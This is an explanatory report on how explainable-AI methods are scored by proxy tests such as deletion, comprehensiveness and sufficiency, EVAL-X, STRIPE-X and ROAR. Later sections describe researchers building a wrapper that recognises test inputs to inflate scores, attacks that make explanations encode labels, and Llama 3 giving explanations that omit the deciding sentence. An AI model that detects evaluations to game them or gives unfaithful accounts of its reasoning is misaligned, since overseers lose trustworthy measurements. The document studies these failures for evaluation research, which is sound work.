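# Do proxy tests of explanations measure explanation quality? The case of tests that ask which information a network uses

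## What these tests measure and what they are meant to stand for

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and people can't find reasons by inspecting that arithmetic. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence therefore develop methods that produce more readable explanations. These methods mark the important parts of the input, give a sentence of justification, or describe what the network holds internally at some point in its computation. To compare them, researchers need to tell good explanations from bad ones, but explanation quality is hard to observe, so they usually score explanations on a substitute task. One common family of substitutes tests whether the information an explanation picks out is useful to a network.

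These tests often use film reviews. For example, a network might take a review as input and output the probability that the reviewer liked the film. Given the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I left smiling", it might output "positive" with a probability, or confidence, of 0.7, and an explanation might mark the words "superb" and "smiling". Such marks often come from feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a number for its importance to the output. The explanation then shows the parts with the highest numbers.

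There are many ways to compute importance scores. LIME alters the input many times, records the network's predictions on the altered versions, and fits a simple model to those predictions. The model's coefficients serve as the scores. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a blank baseline input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input along the way. Attention scores are weights that many language networks already compute when they combine the representations of different words. These methods can produce quite different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order of importance. When two rankings conflict, at most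 one can correctly answer a given question about the network, and a reader has no obvious way to tell which.

### What people want from an explanation

Someone who sees the marks on "superb" and "smiling" may want to know whether these two words really drove the 0.7. She may want to predict the network's verdict on the next review. She may need to make a decision, such as whether to publish the label without checking it. Or she may be less interested in the network than in what audiences enjoy about films.

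Explanations can be judged by several criteria, meaning the qualities or uses that a test should track. Most of the tests below are meant to track faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network actually computes. Plausibility is how believable the explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that much of the literature conflated the two. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning help towards a user's own goal. Another criterion is whether an explanation helps a person predict the network's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe forward simulation, which tests this directly: a person receives an input and an explanation and must say what the network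 will output, whether or not that output is correct. They also count scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting explanations. Practitioners seem to share this interest. When Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data as a goal, the same share named trust, and 52.9% named debugging.

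One explanation can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Suppose the film network has learned to rely on a studio's name because most training reviews of that studio's films were positive. An explanation that marks the name is faithful. It helps a developer find the fault, and it helps anyone predict how the network will classify reviews of the studio's next film. But it looks odd to an ordinary reader, who learns little from it about what makes a film enjoyable.

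*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to separate faithfulness from plausibility. If someone replaces a network with one that reaches the same answer in a different way, but keeps the original network's accurate and convincing explanation, readers will find the explanation as convincing as before, although it no longer describes the network in use.

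An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the network is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the network when the marks look sensible and distrust it when they don't. Their decisions would improve, even though every mark would misrepresent the network's reasoning. The case is fictional and extreme, but the effect requires only some correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the network is right. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as courts, where a judge might mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the network's actual reasons.

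### Why researchers use proxies

Faithfulness compares an explanation with a computation whose reasons nobody can observe. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge it at all, since anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For the same reason nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to test against. Researchers can measure help to a person, but at a price. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep:

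- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, for instance doctors who diagnose patients with an explained system.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal definition of quality.

Experiments with people take time, money and ethical approval. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes application-grounded evaluation as rare in research on language networks for that reason, and adds that a good test without people is itself very hard to design for explanations that mark the input. The balance has stayed lopsided. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024: 56% claimed to evaluate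 faithfulness and 11% included a user study. (The model's answers matched the authors' own on 88% of a small sample of 25, so the percentages are approximate.)

Researchers fill this gap with a proxy, a measurable task or score used in place of the explanation quality they care about. The proxy's usefulness depends on its validity, the degree to which differences in the score reflect differences in that quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation in question. They also accepted such tests for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They listed which proxies suit which applications as an open problem.

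### How the tests work

An information-usefulness test scores an explanation by how well a network performs with or without the information that the explanation marks or states. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defines two such tests for images. The deletion test ranks pixels by their importance scores, removes them starting with the most important, and records the probability the network gives its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the curve drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts with an image that shows almost nothing and restores pixels in order of importance. Here a larger area is better, because restoring the pixels that matter should raise the probability quickly.

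"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch of restored pixels on a blank canvas could lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they begin insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image. For deletion, they paint the pixels a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours importance maps that spread over a wide area, while deletion favours sharp ones. It prefers deletion because that test begins with the real image and stays near it for longer.

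For text, the best-known pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Write m(x) for the network's confidence in its prediction from the whole review x, m(r) for its confidence in that same prediction from the marked words r alone, and m(x without r) for its confidence once the marked words are gone. Then:

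comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(r) − m(x)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the explanation includes all the words that the prediction needs, and sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to produce the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency so that lower is better, but this report reverses the sign so that higher is better for both scores.

In the example review, the network gives 0.7 to "positive". Suppose its confidence falls to 0.4 without "superb" and "smiling", and to 0.65 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05. The explanation looks good on both scores, because removing the two words makes the network lean towards "negative", while keeping only those words barely lowers its confidence in "positive".

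An attribution method ranks all the words, so someone has to decide how many of them count as marked. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Their results for a film-review classifier, with the sign of sufficiency reversed as above, were:

| Method | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | −0.097 |
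| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | −0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | −0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | −0.330 |

The agreement column measures how high each method ranks the words that people had marked, with 1 as the maximum. By that measure, attention comes first and LIME is barely better than chance. By comprehensiveness, LIME comes first and attention last of the three real methods. A researcher who used agreement with people as a stand-in for faithfulness would therefore have picked a different method from one who deleted words. Both scores in the table also separate every real method from random marks, but that separation depends on the network. On long articles about clinical trials, where the classifier performed poorly, random marks had a comprehensiveness of −0.001, and attention (−0.002) and LIME (0.006) scored about the same.

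Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also contradict each other. If a review contains two equally positive words and the explanation marks only one, the marked word alone may keep the network's confidence high, which gives good sufficiency. Deleting that word changes little because the other remains, so comprehensiveness is close to zero. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this type to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which redundant words violate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They take this to mean that "faithful" leaves several choices open, which have to be made according to how the explanation will be used.

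All the scores so far rely on the original network's outputs, often for inputs unlike any it saw in training. A review with most of its words removed is one such out-of-distribution input, and the network's prediction for it may not be sensible. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an evaluator model, a separate network trained to predict the label from partly hidden inputs. During training, each part of the input is hidden at random with probability one half, so the evaluator is used to incomplete inputs. Because the hiding doesn't depend on the content, the pattern of gaps contains no information about the label. To score an explanation, one gives the evaluator only the parts the explanation marks and measures how well it predicts the label.

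Replacing the original network with a separate evaluator can change what the test measures. If the evaluator learned from the true labels of the reviews, a high score means that the marked words are good evidence about whether the reviewer liked the film, but not necessarily that the original network used them. Jethani and colleagues allow the evaluator to approximate either the relation between inputs and labels in the data or the behaviour of a trained network.

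Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, put the idea of usefulness into the language of information theory. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With X_S for the marked parts of the input and Y for the network's output, it is the average

I(X_S; Y) = E[log p(Y | X_S) − log p(Y)]

and the best explanation of a given size, say ten words, is the choice of words that makes this as large as possible. Suppose the network calls half of all reviews positive. Its verdict then carries one bit of uncertainty. Marked words that always settle the verdict share the full bit with it, and words that leave the odds at nine to one share about 0.53 bits. Marking does not affect the term log p(Y), so the whole exercise amounts to choosing the words from which the network's output is easiest to predict. Nobody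 can compute p(Y | X_S) exactly for a large network. Chen and colleagues train a second network to approximate it, together with the network that selects the words.

They tested the method on a film-review classifier with about 90% accuracy, marking ten words in reviews that averaged 231 words. When the classifier received only those ten words, with the rest replaced by zeros, it repeated its original prediction for over 90% of the reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of a sample of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% that earlier work had found for people who read the full review. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that the words help people understand the classifier. A more cautious reading is that people may match the classifier without learning anything about how it works, because it is usually right about whether a review is positive,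 and a person who recognises praise will usually give the same answer.

### The case for the tests, and the inference they rely on

These tests take little computation, and their results are easier to reproduce than human ratings. Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency at a single cut-off takes three runs of the network per review: one on the whole text, one without the marked words, and one on the marked words alone. Anyone with the same network and deletion rule will get the same numbers, whereas two panels of human raters might give different ratings.

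The stronger argument for leaving human judgment out of these tests is that a network may rely on evidence people would not choose. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road beneath it. If an explanation correctly marks the road, a test that compares the marks with a box people drew around the car will penalise it. A deletion test will credit it, because the network's confidence falls when the road is removed. Similarly, if the film network misreads a sarcastic review as praise, people would accept no evidence for its answer, but deleting the marked words can still show whether they produced it. There is therefore a good case that tests without human judgment are better for measuring faithfulness, as well as cheaper. Even so, DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and declined to treat any one score, including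 their own, as decisive.

A reader who judges an explanation by its score on these tests infers that if the information is useful to the network, the explanation that marks it is good. This inference can go wrong in two places.

An explanation may score highly even when the words it marks contain no useful evidence, because the choice of words can reveal the label. For example, an encoding explanation could mark a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one, and a judge who had learned the code could tell the label from the punctuation mark. A score can also rise because someone changed the network or the method of deleting words, even though the explanations stayed the same.

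Evidence may also be useful to the network without serving the criterion. Some inputs are suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label alone but improve the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. For example, if some reviewers praise every film, the film network can use a reviewer's name to discount the praise, even though the name alone predicts nothing. An explanation that marks the name deserves its score because the network uses the name. The mark is correct for an engineer auditing the network, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that this reviewer tends to like films.

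## Explanations that reveal the answer without giving reasons

An explanation can reveal a classifier's label without giving a reason for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, illustrate this danger with classifiers that work in two stages. A selector network reads a whole review and marks one token, and a predictor network has to name the label from that token alone. The selector could reveal the label by marking a comma for one label and a full stop for the other.

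### How a code arises without intent

Nobody has to program such a code. It can appear whenever a developer trains the selector and the predictor together, as Chen and colleagues did in 2018 with their method L2X. Training rewards both networks for the same thing, the probability that the predictor gives to the right label, and usually charges a small price λ for each marked part. The two networks jointly maximise the average of

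log p(label | marked parts) − λ × (number of marked parts)

This formula does not require the marked parts to contain evidence. The selector receives the whole input, so it can classify the input itself, and the predictor can learn which choice of parts goes with which label.

Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are labels, the best solution marks at most one part. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and there are only ten digits, so a selector can reserve one pixel position for each digit and mark that position whatever the pixel contains. L2X did something similar. With one marked pixel per image, its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the full image.

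Joint training can also hide an input that matters for every prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the better guide to that risk when the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better when the level is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to decide which image to mark, and the predictor can work out the troponin result from which image it receives. A doctor who reads the explanation sees a heart scan and never learns that a blood test made it relevant. Inputs like troponin, which determine what other inputs matter, are called control-flow inputs. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours leaving them out, since marking them is penalised and gives the predictor no information it can't already infer.

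### A judge that has not learned the code

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues proposed the evaluator model described earlier, which they call EVAL-X. Because it is trained on inputs with random gaps, it cannot learn a code.

An earlier test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), lacks this protection. It deletes the marked parts from all the data and trains a new network on what remains, so that inputs with deletions are no longer unfamiliar. But the new network can learn to infer the label from the positions of the gaps. *Don't be fooled* (2023) repeats this objection and adds that retraining takes a lot of computation, because every type of explanation needs a new network. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues re-examine the approach in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* and describe unfamiliar inputs as a major concern with tests that don't use retraining.

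Jethani and colleagues also built an explanation method on the same principle, REAL-X. Its predictor learns only from random gaps, and its selector then has to find parts from which that predictor can tell the label. They compared it with L2X and with INVASE, another jointly trained method. To make sure that any difference came from joint training, they added BASE-X, which copies REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two networks together. On the handwritten digits the results were:

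| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When each method is scored with its own predictor, all four are within about three points of each other in accuracy. When they are scored with EVAL-X instead, L2X falls almost to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. BASE-X loses 36 points and REAL-X loses seven, which is good evidence that joint training caused most of the drop.

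Artificial data allowed a more direct check because the experimenters knew which inputs produced the label. They made three datasets with eleven inputs each, and the eleventh was a control-flow input that determined which group of the others counted. REAL-X marked this input in every case, while the jointly trained methods marked it in 24.3% to 61.5% of cases. On the first dataset, INVASE scored higher than REAL-X when each used its own predictor (71.3% against 70.1%), but lower under EVAL-X (66.8% against 68.6%). However, 10.7% of the inputs REAL-X marked on that dataset were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

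REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X trains its evaluator, so a high EVAL-X score for REAL-X partly reflects this shared training. A study of chest X-rays compared methods using both EVAL-X and the judgements of radiologists, which do not depend on that training. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart in 5,600 images, about half of which showed one. A network that received whole images was 78.0% accurate. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X dropped from 74.3% to 51.7%, so EVAL-X did little better than chance with the regions they marked. Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the marked regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average rank, with 1 as the best, was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

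The rankings support the EVAL-X result that the jointly trained methods had marked regions with little visible evidence. They support claims about faithfulness less strongly, because a network may use something in the image that a radiologist wouldn't.

### Two attacks on EVAL-X

In 2023 Hsia and colleagues showed that explanations could encode a verdict and still pass EVAL-X. (The next section describes how the same paper inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency by a different method.) Jethani and colleagues had suggested that encoding would show up as a sharp fall from a method's own accuracy to its EVAL-X accuracy. Hsia and colleagues took "sharp" to mean ten percentage points. Their film-review classifier was 92.5% accurate, so the threshold for EVAL-X accuracy was 82.5%.

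Their first attack needs only the classifier's verdict and a table of word frequencies. For each word in the training reviews, it divides the word's frequency under one label by its frequency under the other. To "explain" a positive verdict, it marks the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews. Someone who has the table can read the verdict back from the marks every time. EVAL-X accuracy, averaged over five training runs of the evaluator, rose with the number of marked words:

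| Words marked | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X therefore detects this attack when the explanation is one or five words long, but misses it at ten words or more. The attack passes only narrowly at ten words, where results varied by about 5.4 points between runs, so a different evaluator could have put the score below the passing mark. The pass is much less doubtful at twenty words or more.

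In the second attack, an attacker with a copy of the evaluator, EVAL-X, tries the words of a review until one makes EVAL-X output the classifier's prediction, then marks that word. A single word is enough to match the classifier's full accuracy. This works partly because accuracy ignores confidence, so a word that moves the evaluator to 51% "positive" counts as much as one that moves it to 99%.

An attacker without access to the evaluator can train imitations of it, since the training method is simple and the data are the classifier's own training reviews. Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations and combined their votes, which was less effective than using the evaluator itself. EVAL-X accuracy was 80.0% with ten marked words, below the line, and rose to 83.0% with 50 and 91.0% with 100.

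Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X is unfit to be a benchmark. They accept that every score leaves something out, but hold that a benchmark exists for people to optimise, so raising the score should bring real improvement. Jethani and colleagues had the narrower aim of detecting codes that arise by accident in joint training. The 2023 attacks don't invalidate the result on digits, where the evaluator exposed such a code.

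### Whether a typical word is a code or a reason

The frequency attack is a less clear counterexample than the comma. In a positive review, it marks the words most typical of positive reviews. These would probably include "superb", which is evidence that the reviewer liked the film. If the marked words indicate the label well, a high EVAL-X score is correct regardless of how someone chose them.

Hsia and colleagues classify these marks as encoding because the attack used the predicted label and had no other access to the network, which is how they define encoding. This definition does identify a failure of faithfulness. If two networks both classify a review as positive, one because of "superb" and the other because of the studio's name, the frequency attack would mark the same words for both, although it can't be right about both. An evaluator trained on the true labels can't detect this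 because the test doesn't use either network.

A reader who cares only about the evidence in the review also has reason to object. In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I left smiling", the attack would mark "superb" if the verdict were positive and "drags" if it were negative, leaving the words that disagree with the verdict unmarked. A reader who knows how the method works can infer the verdict more reliably from which word is marked than from the word itself.

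### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn that difference into a definition. An explanation consists of a choice of positions and the contents of those positions. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the contents found there, y the label, and E_v a variable that equals 1 when the explanation marks exactly the positions v. An explanation method encodes if, for some of the explanations it actually produces, y and E_v are statistically dependent once x_v is known. For such explanations

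p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v)

The right-hand side gives the odds of the label for someone who sees these words. The left-hand side gives the odds for someone who also knows that the method chose them. The sides differ only if (1) the words don't determine whether the method would choose them, and (2) knowing that it did gives more information about the label. A method that chooses between two words by coin toss meets only the first condition, so it doesn't encode.

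Selecting the full stop meets both conditions. Nearly every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't change the odds of either verdict, but the fact that it was selected reveals the verdict. Marking the heart scan but not the troponin result also counts, because the choice to mark the scan reveals the troponin result.

Puli and colleagues also give an example for typical words. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the phrase "not great" describes the film, but "terrible" is more strongly associated with bad reviews. A method can therefore use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then mark "terrible" to signal that prediction.

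This definition makes encoding a matter of degree, which helps in analysing the frequency attack. The attack's choice of words always reveals the classifier's prediction, which is correct 92.5% of the time. EVAL-X, which predicts from the words alone, was correct 61.5% of the time with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. The gap between the two accuracies roughly measures how much the choice reveals beyond the words themselves. It is 31 points with one word, nine with ten and almost zero with a hundred. On this reading, the one-word explanations mostly encode the prediction and the hundred-word explanations mostly provide evidence, even though the same procedure produced them.

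If a method doesn't encode, the two sides of the formula are equal, and a reader who can predict the label from the explanation can do so from its visible contents. Puli and colleagues call such explanations "what you see is what you get".

### What EVAL-X can and cannot rule out

Puli and colleagues also respond to the 2023 attacks by distinguishing two requirements for a score. A weak detector of encoding gives its highest possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector scores every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

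The proof of weak detection assumes that the evaluator knows the exact probabilities, that the score is the average log-probability of the label, and that explanations may be as long as necessary. Hsia and colleagues used a trained evaluator, mostly reported accuracy, and fixed the number of words, so their attacks don't contradict the theorem. Puli and colleagues construct a badly trained evaluator that gives a perfect score to marks on pure noise. They also point to an experiment on retinal images in *Don't be fooled* in which small explanations scored higher than the full image. This can't happen with exact probabilities, because part of an image never contains more information than the whole.

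The limit on length causes trouble even with a perfect evaluator. Puli and colleagues show this with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c shows heads, the label copies a with probability 0.9. If c shows tails, it copies b with probability 0.9. An explanation may mark only one coin. One method marks a or b, whichever counts, and so conceals c. Someone who sees only coin a knows that it matches the label with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when a counts) and 0.5 (when it doesn't). The method's EVAL-X score, in natural logarithms, is therefore

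0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 ≈ −0.44

A method that always marks c scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, because c alone gives no information about the label. This method makes the same choice every time, so it doesn't encode, yet it scores lower than the method that conceals c. No one-coin explanation scores higher than −0.44, so a developer who optimised EVAL-X under the one-coin limit could easily end up with an encoding explanation.

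### A score with a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose instead, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[I(E_v; y | x_v)]

The term in brackets is the mutual information between the choice and the label once the contents are known, averaged over the explanations. It is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. The weight α was 20 in all their experiments. For the method that marks whichever of a and b counts, the bracketed term is about 0.10, so the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.48. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below minus the entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels, so any lower score is a sign of encoding.

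STRIPE-X was tested on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left were coloured, and each of the two on the right was a photograph of a cat or a dog. The colour of the top-left patch determined which photograph supplied the label.

| What the explanation marks | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding colour and the photograph that counts | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
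| Always the bottom-right photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The photograph that counts, without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The one patch most typical of the predicted label | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position is a code for the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding methods above a method that always selects the bottom-right photograph. STRIPE-X ranks all three below it, with scores below −0.69. ROAR does worse than either test because it gives its best score to both the full explanation and two of the encoding explanations. Once the photograph that determines the label is removed, the remaining patches contain no information about the label, and ROAR gives a high score to any explanation that has this effect.

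Another remedy has the same weakness. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) compares how well a network predicts the label from the marked parts and from the unmarked ones. Accuracy should be high from the marked parts and low from the rest. This check would expose the full-stop code, because "superb" would still be among the unmarked words, but it would miss a concealed control-flow input, because that input doesn't help prediction without the part that the explanation has marked.

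A strict limit on explanation length brought back the fault that REAL-X was designed to remove. When Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on these images and allowed it to mark only one patch, it marked the photograph that counted and left out the colour on every image. On simulated data with a limit of one input, it left the control-flow input unmarked in at least 80% of cases. REAL-X had always marked that input in the 2021 experiments, which penalised each marked input but set no limit on the number.

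Encoding doesn't require a trained selector either. Puli and colleagues built a small attention network whose highest attention weight always falls on the input that counts and never on the control-flow input. They also asked Llama 3, a large language model, to classify short artificial reviews and select every word it had based its answer on. One review read "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the last sentence was instead "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", it selected the adjective attached to the day. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie and left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

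How much this omission matters depends on how the explanation is used. Most people would also answer "hollow" if asked why the first review is negative. But a developer might train a smaller network on such explanations, and Puli and colleagues warn that this network could learn to ignore the sentence that determined the answer. The definition covers both this omission and the full-stop code, although the marked adjective, unlike the full stop, is real evidence.

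STRIPE-X can also favour less informative explanations. Strong detection requires every explanation without encoding to score higher than any with it, however uninformative it is. In the image test, always choosing the bottom-right photograph scores higher than choosing the photograph that counts, although the bottom-right one is irrelevant whenever the colour points to the other. A person who could see only one patch might reasonably prefer the encoding explanation. STRIPE-X also guarantees only that, for any given pair of explanations, some weight α puts them in the right order. The slighter the encoding, the larger α has to be, so no single value is sure to work for all pairs. Raising α magnifies any error in the penalty, which also has to come from a trained network.

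Puli and colleagues' definition, like an evaluator model, can apply either to the data or to a network. It can measure faithfulness only if the labels come from the network's own outputs. Even then, STRIPE-X compares inputs with outputs and doesn't examine the computation between them.

All these scores apply to explanations that mark parts of an input. Puli and colleagues leave free-text explanations to future work, though these can also reveal a prediction. A later section describes false statements about a network's internal state that still carry a usable signal.

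## Scores that rise while the explanations stay the same

Unlike EVAL-X, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the explained network's own outputs. This is a weakness because the scores depend on the network's confidence for reviews with words removed, and a developer can change that confidence without changing anything a user would notice. Hsia and colleagues did this to a film-review classifier in the same paper in which they attacked EVAL-X. The classifier's scores rose steeply, while its predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same.

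### A wrapper that recognises the test

A handful of marked words doesn't look like an ordinary review, and neither does a review with those words cut out. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, the detector, to recognise which kind of input it has received and which label the classifier gave the original review. They then placed the classifier and the detector inside a wrapper that follows three rules:

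- For a whole review, return the classifier's own answer.
- For the marked words alone, return the original label with confidence 1.
- For a review without its marked words, return the original label with confidence 0.

In the example from the first section, the wrapper keeps the confidence for the whole review at 0.7, lowers the confidence without the marked words from 0.4 to 0, and raises the confidence for those words alone from 0.65 to 1. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from −0.05 to 0.3, although the explanation still marks "superb" and "smiling".

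In the experiment, each explanation marked the top 10% of the words. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the two labels, was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. The other scores changed as follows:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, plain | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, plain | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
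| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random marks | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random marks score 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. The paper prints identical figures for random marks on film reviews and on another dataset, so one set may be a copying error. Wrapped random marks also score higher on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, with 0.75 compared with 0.31 for the best unwrapped method.

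Averaged over the four methods, the sum of the two scores rose from 0.14 to 0.78. It cannot exceed 1, as the definitions show:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [m(x) − m(x without r)] + [m(r) − m(x)] = m(r) − m(x without r)

Both remaining terms are probabilities, so their difference is at most 1. Because the network's confidence for the whole review, m(x), has cancelled out, the sum depends only on the network's outputs for the two cut-up texts. A developer who controls those outputs controls the sum.

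Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness, which had more room to rise. Without the marked words, the plain classifier's average confidence was still 77.7%, when the ideal is zero. With only the marked words, it was already 85.8%. The detector's mistakes kept the wrapped scores below the maximum. On film reviews, the detector was right between 85.0% and 93.7% of the time, depending on the explanation method.

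### What the experiment leaves open

A defender of the two scores can answer that the wrapped classifier is a different function from the plain one. The classifiers agree on whole reviews, but the wrapped one loses its confidence when the marked words are removed, and comprehensiveness measures this correctly. The disagreement is about what an explanation should describe. Someone who wants to know why the network called an actual review positive learns nothing new from the wrapper, because the same computation produced the verdict.

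Ordinary networks also contain no detector, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.89 measures how far a determined developer could push the score, not the error in normal use. The attack is most relevant to a public ranking in which each entrant supplies both a network and its explanations. A researcher who compares LIME with attention on a classifier she trained herself doesn't have to worry about a hidden wrapper, though she does have to worry about how the classifier handles inputs unlike its training data.

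Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in an ordinary network. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images altered in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

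This makes a deletion test hard to interpret. If almost any deletion ruins the prediction, even a bad explanation will appear to have found the important pixels. Hooker and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label. Accuracy without retraining still fell quickly when they deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones.

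Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for one particular trained network, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the drop. A network that was used to such inputs would be a different network. They object instead that the score reflects things people don't expect it to reflect. They imagine a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words, and a test that replaces the word with a blank "mask" token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token, which never appeared in its training data. That output depends largely on the random numbers training started with and on the designer's choices, but a person who reads "this word was important" expects to learn what the network picked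 up from the data.

This version of the argument also counters the defence of the wrapped scores, because the data did little to shape the behaviour that comprehensiveness measures, even if that behaviour is real.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, the retraining test from the previous section, as a repair. For every image in the training and test sets, it ranks the pixels by importance and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation method. In the artificial example with the worst possible ranking, ROAR behaved correctly, as accuracy stayed level until the deletions reached the four informative inputs.

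On photographs, three well-known methods did no better than random marks and often did worse. These were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method). All three had seemed to work when the network was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random marks. Both make 15 noisy copies of the image, compute an explanation for each and combine the results. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the 15 explanations, was no better than random marks.

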